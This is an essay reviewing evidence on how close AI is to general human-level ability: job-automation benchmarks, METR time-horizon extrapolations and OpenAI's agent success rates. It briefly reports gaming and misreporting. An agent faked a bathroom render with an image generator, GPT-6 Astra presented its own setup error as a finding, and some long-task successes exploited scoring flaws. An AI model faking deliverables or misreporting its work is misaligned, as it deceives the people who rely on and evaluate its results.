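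At its best, AI has solved a problem that no mathematician had. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, and by his account he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

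Under the definition, however, proving the Riemann hypothesis is only one task in one family. Proofs are also unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check whether they are right. Even within technical work, models differ in their strengths. Jaeho Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 for software engineering, below the 167 of the older Claude Fable 5.1.

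### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that people at Epoch had done as part of their jobs. He explains in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* that he chose tasks that would be hard for AI because they needed long planning, creativity or taste. The agents failed all three, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

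Epoch then built a larger test, with six models and 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that staff grade each result by hand against a rubric, a list of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% each.

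*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable and Astra score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index, so the index did not predict the 17-point gap between them.

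The models generally did well at coding and data analysis and worse at tasks that depend on judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. A good human researcher might make the same setup mistake but would wonder why so many answers were blank. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read, whereas Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one. Hong found in November that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

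A model that scores 82% may be less than 82% of the way to doing the job because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it may be earning its points on the easier items in the rubric. For example, a model can propose promising research directions but fail to turn one into an experiment that anyone could run. AI can still save time on a task it fails. Suppose a designer needs five hours to make a chart, but only one hour to check an AI's version and two to repair it. The AI saves her two hours, though Epoch still needs a designer.

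The result of zero tasks passed also slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are also a small sample, and human employees' first drafts often need corrections too. Still, the test has an advantage over most benchmarks because the people who would have to use the work set the standard.

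### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to a much wider range of jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected 240 real projects from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. The projects total over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI.

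An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human evaluators then compare its work with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, or about 38 of 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark both give 16.1% for the same month. These results don't include GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 or any other model from the autumn, so the current rate is probably higher.

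The rate rose about sixfold in nine months. Extrapolating that growth, which would take the rate close to 100% by spring 2027, is a poor way to forecast it because agents complete the easiest projects first. The models alone did not improve sixfold, since part of the rise came from better equipment. The testers gave the newer models a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The critic helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. Using this equipment is legitimate because the question is what AI can do with a good setup.

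One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the evaluators would not have accepted the work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was a malformed block without textures.

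That trick also shows why it is hard to have AI grade such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then estimated an automation rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5, when the human evaluators had found 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it, which is the kind of task that is hard for the agents too. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Automated grades are therefore reasonable for comparing models but bad for measuring how close any of them is to human level.

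Tests of office work give much higher scores. The best known is GDPval, in which OpenAI asks experts from 44 occupations to compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had equalled or beaten the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model completed 2.5% of the projects. A more recent test, APEX-Agents, covers tasks that take several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The best agent scores 75.5% on *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard run by Mercor, which built the test.

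GPT-5.2 matches professionals most of the time on GDPval but almost never on the Remote Labor Index, largely because the two tests cover different work. The scoring explains little of the gap, since both measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. GDPval consists mainly of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a language model can write directly. The Remote Labor Index includes freelance work such as animation and architecture, which requires operating complicated software and repeatedly looking at the result, and models are much weaker at both. A single flaw can also make this kind of work unusable, such as bad prongs on a ring, while a memo with one clumsy paragraph is still usable.

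The more relevant test depends on the job. GDPval is closer to a financial analyst's work, and the Remote Labor Index is closer to an animator's. But the definition requires AI to do both jobs, so the lower score matters more for general AI.

Office work becomes much harder for AI when nobody has gathered the materials beforehand. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, reproduces weeks-long projects with information scattered across thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The best-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the requirements.

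The 3% is so low partly because it counts only flawless results. If a report has 20 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all 20 only about 12% of the time. Both 90% and 12% are accurate success rates for that model. An average over requirements, like Epoch's 82%, measures how much of the work AI can do. The share of tasks completed without a fault is closer to how often a firm could use the result without checking it, although firms do accept small faults from people.

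Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that AI matches humans on every cognitive digital task. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index for Epoch AI and concluded that the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained to show that AI could automate a whole profession. In a real job, people have to work out what the task is, and clients can change their minds halfway through. The tests also grade files the AI produces, so they provide little evidence of whether it could run a meeting or keep an angry customer on the phone.

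Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval for a different reason. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects will be concentrated in a few. Their own test leaves out government and real estate in favour of fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This is sensible for tracking where the newest models will matter most, but it makes the test less useful for judging how close today's systems are to general AI, which would also have to do the digital work in the omitted fields.

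On the Remote Labor Index, AI agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took professionals longer, so the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, does not describe the results well. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

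### Has general AI already arrived?

Some people conclude from the same evidence that human-level AI has already arrived. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published a comment in *Nature* called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They argue that general intelligence means enough breadth and depth of ability, and that we should judge machines by the standards we apply to one another. We consider people generally intelligent even if they make mistakes or know nothing about chemistry, so in their view an AI does not have to be perfect, master every field or think as humans do. They conclude that current language models meet this standard.

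This is a reasonable way to use the word "intelligence", but AI could have a general mind, as Chen and colleagues argue, and still be unable to do an animator's job. The forecasts for 2028 or 2050 are mostly about what AI will be able to do in place of people, so calling today's models intelligent doesn't change those dates.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, calls the model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This definition is much closer to the digital-task one, but it is easier to meet because it requires matching only most experts on most tasks and leaves out dealing with other people.

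Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 in a year and take twenty minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter alerting equipment salespeople to park and water projects before cities invited bids. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had done this in a semester. However, he stopped the experiment before the business opened, partly because he worried that it would give customers too little for their money. The experiment therefore tested the plan but not the year of work that would follow.

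Mollick also had Fable rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thinks the result would have taken people months, and his checks found no major errors. But the first version was dull, though accurate, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. Mollick isn't sure whether the model's taste or his own instructions caused the problems. Epoch's staff saw a similar problem in the crowded chart, even though the model had plenty of examples to follow, which suggests that better instructions would not solve it entirely.

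Todd wrote his essay in reply to people on X who were saying that GPT-5.3 and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, were AGI. He grants that they are superhuman at some things. But most well-known definitions of AGI require human-level performance on nearly all cognitive tasks, and he lists several at which AI was worse than almost anyone: managing a project lasting more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, and judging how confident to be in its own statements.

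Some of his examples have dated quickly. He wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation and couldn't finish a Pokémon game that children can beat. By autumn, models were scoring over 70% on long computer tasks and winning most of their games of *Slay the Spire*, so those examples no longer support the argument that general AI is far away. His first and last examples have held up better. Fable 5 rarely got everything right on the multi-week office projects, and GPT-6 Astra confidently reported its own error as a discovery.

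Todd also responds to a subtler version of the claim, that the models are already intelligent enough and only lack the right software around them. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills. Even if they weren't, we won't have general AI until somebody builds that software. On the Remote Labor Index, a better setup raised the scores but most of the projects still failed, which supports both points.

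He also worries about what would happen in practice if people accepted that AGI is already here. They may see that life has changed little and decide that AGI was never a big deal, which would leave them unprepared for a system that really could do nearly everything a person can.

### Above, near and below human level

Most of these tests don't report how people would score, so some placements in the table are a matter of judgement. The evidence on long-term memory is the oldest, and AI systems' inability to keep learning after training is also one of the main reasons given for thinking that general AI is far off.

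| Ability | Level | Evidence | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling facts, in many languages | Above | Models know more languages than any person | Todd |
| Proving theorems | Above | Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's guidance | Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Speed at computer tasks | Above | About 40 minutes, against 1.6 hours for a person | OpenAI; Clark |
| Making realistic images | Near | People identify them 54% of the time | Epoch AI |
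| Working out the rules of a new game | Near | 79% on the standard setup; 100% on an adapted one | Mowshowitz |
| Easy questions, one try | Near | 96% to 98% | Kelly and colleagues |
| Self-contained tasks in banking, law and consulting | Near | 75.5% | Mercor |
| Easy questions, right every time | Below | 86%; most errors are visual | Kelly and colleagues |
| Research and design to an employee's standard | Below | 82% of requirements; no task passed | Hong |
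| Complete freelance projects | Below | 15.8% in July 2026 | Center for AI Safety |
| Office projects that last weeks | Below | 3% without a fault | The Decoder |
| Noticing its own poor work | Below | Fixed problems only after a person complained | Mollick |
| Storing long-term memories | Below | 0 out of 10 in 2025; no newer score | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Calls, meetings and managing people | Unclear | The job tests grade finished files | – |

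## Does the growing length of tasks point to general AI within a few years?

In 2019 the best language model could do software tasks that take a person about two seconds. By autumn 2026 the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's chart of this growth is now one of the best-known arguments that general AI will arrive soon, because anyone can extend the line and see when it reaches tasks that take a month or a year. The argument is that an AI that could do a year of a person's work unaided could do most remote jobs. But the line may not stay straight, and nearly all the tasks used to draw it are software tasks that a program can grade.

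### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, they timed skilled people with about five years' experience. Choosing which of four files is a shell script takes about three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that suits times differing by multiples. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

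The researchers then gave each task to each model about eight times, running the model as an agent. A program scored every attempt, and the researchers converted each score to a success or a failure. Models succeed less often at longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p equals one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

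METR's Frontier Risk Report estimated that the best public models of early 2026 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 12 hours and an 80% chance for tasks of 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those values give a β of two-thirds. Such a model would have a 39% chance of completing a 24-hour task, 61% for a six-hour task and 72% for a three-hour task.

METR corrects the most common misreadings of these numbers on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another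 third and had mixed results on the rest. METR only counts a task as long if it can't easily be divided among many workers, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Where the line leads

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the 50% horizon grew from two seconds to 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* and found faster growth among recent models. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

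| Measurement | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent frontier models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The November rate is slower than the 89-day one, but METR had changed the tasks in between, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed.

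A reasonable starting point for extrapolation is a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. According to Metavert, METR judged that the companies' best internal models had probably reached at least that level by then. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. From 16 hours, the horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, and about seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

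| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | Date, doubling every 3.6 months | Date, doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | March 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | April 2028 | April 2030 |

We can already check the first row roughly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal. September is one month later than the fast rate implies and three months earlier than the slow one, although METR used different tasks for the two measurements. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Both rates now give earlier dates, because the models of early 2026 were already well above the old trend line.

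Even a large error in the starting point has a limited effect on the forecast. If the true horizon in March was 1.6 hours instead of 16, reaching any given length would take 3.3 more doublings, or 12 extra months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one. An error in the growth rate matters more as the target gets longer. For tasks that take a working year, the two rates already give dates two years apart.

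Some people use this trend to predict when general AI will arrive. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the January revision, treats the current rate as "suggestive of short (median 3-year) timelines to AGI". It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can increase that share tenfold from 1%, but not from 50%. The slowdown had not yet appeared in November, when the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year. Growth could also accelerate if AI speeds up its own development, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests it is doing at one company.

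### Reliability

An employer would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time, so the 50% horizon overstates the length of tasks that models can do reliably enough for work. The horizon is shorter at higher success rates, and how much shorter depends on how the failures arise.

If an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is 0.693/λ. The 80% horizon is 0.223/λ, or 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.010/λ, or about 1.5% of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to five hours and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

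Real models are less reliable than a constant failure rate would predict. According to Metavert, METR judged that the internal models with 50% horizons of 16 hours or more had an 80% horizon of three to four hours. For the public models with 50% horizons of 12 hours, a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR measured about 1.5. Tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI, and some short ones include a step the model cannot do. GPT-5 failed many tasks on every attempt, so its failures were not just bad luck.

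METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. Extending its curve for the 12-hour models to 99% gives 44 seconds. That extrapolation is not a measurement, but it shows that a 12-hour horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right almost every time.

Retrying a task helps a model less than it would if the attempts were independent, because a model tends to succeed or fail at the same tasks each time. With four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance, a model would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, examined METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They calculate that if attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. GPT-5 would probably have completed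 no more than about two-thirds of its two-hour tasks, however often it tried them. Outside tests, somebody also has to recognise which attempt succeeded.

Still, unreliability may only delay the dates. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is an eighth as long as the 50% horizon, it is three doublings behind, or 11 months at the fast rate and 21 months at the slow one. A 99% horizon would be about six doublings behind with a constant failure rate and about ten on METR's curve. That is a lag of two to three years at the fast rate and three and a half to six years at the slow one. So if AI succeeds at month-long tasks half the time in 2027, it might not succeed nearly every time until 2030, even if growth stays fast.

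We shouldn't require AI to be perfect, though. In the original study, the hired professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer sets of tasks. Engineers at work probably do better, since they can ask a colleague or take another day. But a 99% standard on difficult projects would be too strict for most of them as well.

### How accurate is the measurement?

METR has the least data on long tasks, which matter most for the forecast. The January version has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The best models could also do too many of the tasks for METR to tell the models apart. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher whose forecast for the year had just proved too low, explains this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon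 of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month.

The estimated horizons and their growth rate also depend on which tasks METR chooses. For the January version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set better but thinks it measures a slightly different quantity.

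Some of the successes recorded on long tasks aren't legitimate. A model might, for example, exploit a flaw in the scoring program without doing the work. In its May risk report, METR rejected at least 16% of the runs that its programs had scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours, according to Metavert. METR corrects the scores of the runs it catches, but catching them takes several human reviewers and will be harder for tasks that last a month.

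METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, though both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart.

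This mostly affects models from the time of GPT-4, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The old and new methods nearly agree on the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they charted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to hours, their chart looked almost the same as METR's. This suggests that the steady rise is real and that the conversion to human hours is the weaker part.

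The extrapolation depends heavily on the conversion. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours may not follow the same pattern. The horizon could jump from a week to a month in one release if difficulty hardly changes over that range. But if difficulty rises steeply, because long projects require something that short ones don't, the horizon could stall even while the models keep improving at the same rate. The November update includes longer tasks, but nobody has timed people on large numbers of month-long ones, which would be very expensive.

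METR treats the time humans take on each task as exact, although it often comes from a few people or an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

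A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the dates by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. The growth rate on the chart could also be too low if METR's strongest engineers attempted the hardest tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The statistical objections barely weaken the claim that AI is quickly getting better at METR's tasks, but they make it much harder to say how long a task the best model can do today.

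### OpenAI's agents at work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Companies have recently begun to publish how well agents do the work their researchers give them, which is a more realistic test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines the company's new automated research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates OpenAI published two months later, in a second report with the same title, were lower than that definition suggests. In October its agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

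These figures also leave out the human help that agents get. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon is still useful, but a person has to be there to notice the problem.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. Code is usually easier to test than most other work, so a task can be easy to check and still be too hard for the agents.

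Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such figures refute the popular extrapolations. METR has not measured every new model, so forecasters sometimes estimate a model's horizon from its score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the estimated horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those the same models achieve in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His ratios imply that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He puts the ratios at 111 and 114 for the original *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project's forecast of rapid progress.

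Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He blames the way people build benchmarks, which leave out messier work because a machine must be able to mark each task as right or wrong.

OpenAI's published success rates are mixed evidence on growth in task length. In October its agents had a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 23% in March on tasks half as long. At that level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's kind of curve through the middle of the two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about two hours and ten minutes in October, doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

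This calculation is crude because it has only two data points for each month, and the 80% figures are far outside the two to eight hours that the data cover. But it suggests how both sides could be right. OpenAI's agents became able to do many more long tasks, at nearly the pace shown in METR's chart, while remaining about as likely as before to fail at short ones. The tasks may also have changed. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved.

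### Why is the gap so large?

The best reply to Naam is that METR times people who are new to a project, because the agent is new to it too. A company's own researchers already know their code and are much faster. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents succeeded as often as METR would expect from the contractors' times, and less often than it would expect from the maintainers' times.

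If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, this difference alone would explain most of the thirtyfold gap. Dividing the gap of 33 by 18 leaves a factor of about two, and dividing it by five leaves about seven. METR acknowledges the difference and advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

Some real research tasks are also impossible, an objection that Naam lists among the responses to his essay. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to get an unworkable idea to work. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 80%. An 80% horizon measured on real work therefore depends heavily on how often researchers assign impossible tasks. METR removes such tasks from its own tests.

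These replies defend METR's measurements better than they defend an early date for general AI. The definition compares AI with people who do the job and know their projects, so an AI that only matches a stranger to the project does not meet it. If AI therefore needs five to 18 times as much progress, it is two to four doublings further away than the chart suggests. Naam's factor of 33, taken at face value, gives five doublings, or 18 months at the fast rate and 35 at the slow one. That is a serious correction to a forecast of 2028, but it does not support a date decades away unless the gap keeps widening.

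Agents have also done better on some real projects than their measured horizons would suggest, as Cotra notes. They have written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. These projects had unusually exact specifications. A compiler, for instance, either translates a test program correctly or it doesn't. An agent may manage a month of very well-specified work and fail at an hour of vague work, so it is hard to name any single length of task that AI can handle.

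### Work that needs judgement

Kinniment and colleagues also tried to measure vaguer work. Their November update includes tasks from AI research whose answers no program can check. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

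The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tests and told MIT Technology Review that the results didn't surprise him. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work found the same weakness. Designing a test of AI is a short job compared with some of the software projects that the same models complete, and a METR researcher could probably sketch a usable idea in an afternoon. A long time horizon therefore doesn't guarantee good results even on short tasks that depend on judgement.

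One good reason to expect this gap is that a program can produce millions of reliable scores for reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics, but not for the choice of a research direction, which might take a year to prove right or wrong. Developers can use scores from people or other models instead, but people are slow and models are easy to fool, as the Center for AI Safety found with its automated judge. A model trained on such scores may learn to make its work look better than it is.

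The best evidence that AI will nevertheless improve at this work comes from the original paper. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. After allowing for length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at about the same rate on the messier half as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau. If judgement tasks behave similarly, AI is behind on them now, but the same few doublings will close the gap.

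However, a program scored even the messiest of those tasks, so they were still more like software tests than like choosing a research direction. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In one round of judgement tasks, none of the models' test designs was useful, but a single round cannot show how quickly AI is improving at such tasks. To learn that, METR would have to repeat them with several generations of models. Until then, both the optimists and the sceptics are guessing at the growth rate on which their disagreement depends.

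### From software to every digital task

If the trend holds, by 2028 AI will probably be able to finish many clearly specified, month-long software projects at least half the time. Forecasting general AI from this trend requires several further assumptions.

One assumption is that other fields are on the same path. METR has found similar exponential growth in several fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is 100 times shorter than software's and grows at the same rate, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or 24 months at the fast rate and 47 at the slow one. In the extrapolation above, software reaches tasks of a working month in March 2027 or early 2028, so this field would reach them in early 2029 or early 2032. General AI has to match humans in every field, including the slowest,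 so even someone who accepts the trend completely could expect it only in the early 2030s.

In some fields, task length may be the wrong measure. The time a task takes humans predicts AI's success well on METR's software tasks, but METR found little relation between the two when it tried the method on video understanding. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Length did not predict success on the Remote Labor Index either. If AI fails to transcribe ten minutes of music because it processes audio poorly, learning to work for a month will not help. In such fields there is no time horizon to extrapolate, and forecasters need other evidence that AI will gain the missing ability.

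The extrapolation also assumes that an AI that can do a long task can learn a job. A true one-year horizon would be good evidence of learning, but a benchmark may not test for it, because a well-specified project can keep its whole history in files. Much of what an accountant learns in a year is never written down. METR's tasks deliberately require none of this unwritten knowledge, to be fair to the agents and to the people it times, so they provide little evidence about how quickly an AI would close the gap between a new hire and an experienced colleague.

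Many jobs don't contain any very long tasks. A call centre operator handles hundreds of short ones, and a year of them still counts as a short task under METR's rule. Today's horizons are already long enough for these jobs, so the operators whom AI has not replaced must be doing something the horizon doesn't measure. Part of it may be reliability, and part is dealing with other people, which METR lists as one of the main ways most jobs differ from its tasks. Success at longer software projects is no evidence that AI is learning to calm an angry customer, so a forecast of general AI needs a separate trend for that.

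## Can the inputs behind recent progress keep growing?

Another argument for an early date starts from the causes of AI progress, which METR's line doesn't show. AI has improved because developers have used more computing power and better algorithms each year, so if they can keep doing that for a few more years, AI should keep improving. Benjamin Todd made this argument in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026. He expects the inputs to keep growing quickly until at least 2028 and their growth to slow around 2030.

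### The four drivers

Todd attributes recent progress to four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents.

A model gets its general knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answer more likely, and developers repeat this with trillions of pieces of text. More computing power lets them use more text and more parameters, so the model can learn subtler patterns. Each tenfold increase in computing power has brought a fairly steady gain on many benchmarks, so each further gain of the same size requires ten times as much computing power as the last.

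Reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason by strengthening the chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers, for example on maths puzzles. Before 2023 this didn't seem to work, because models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a correct answer, which left little to strengthen. Once models were reliable enough, they improved very quickly. On a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. In autumn 2024 o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason this way, scored 70%, about as well as the experts.

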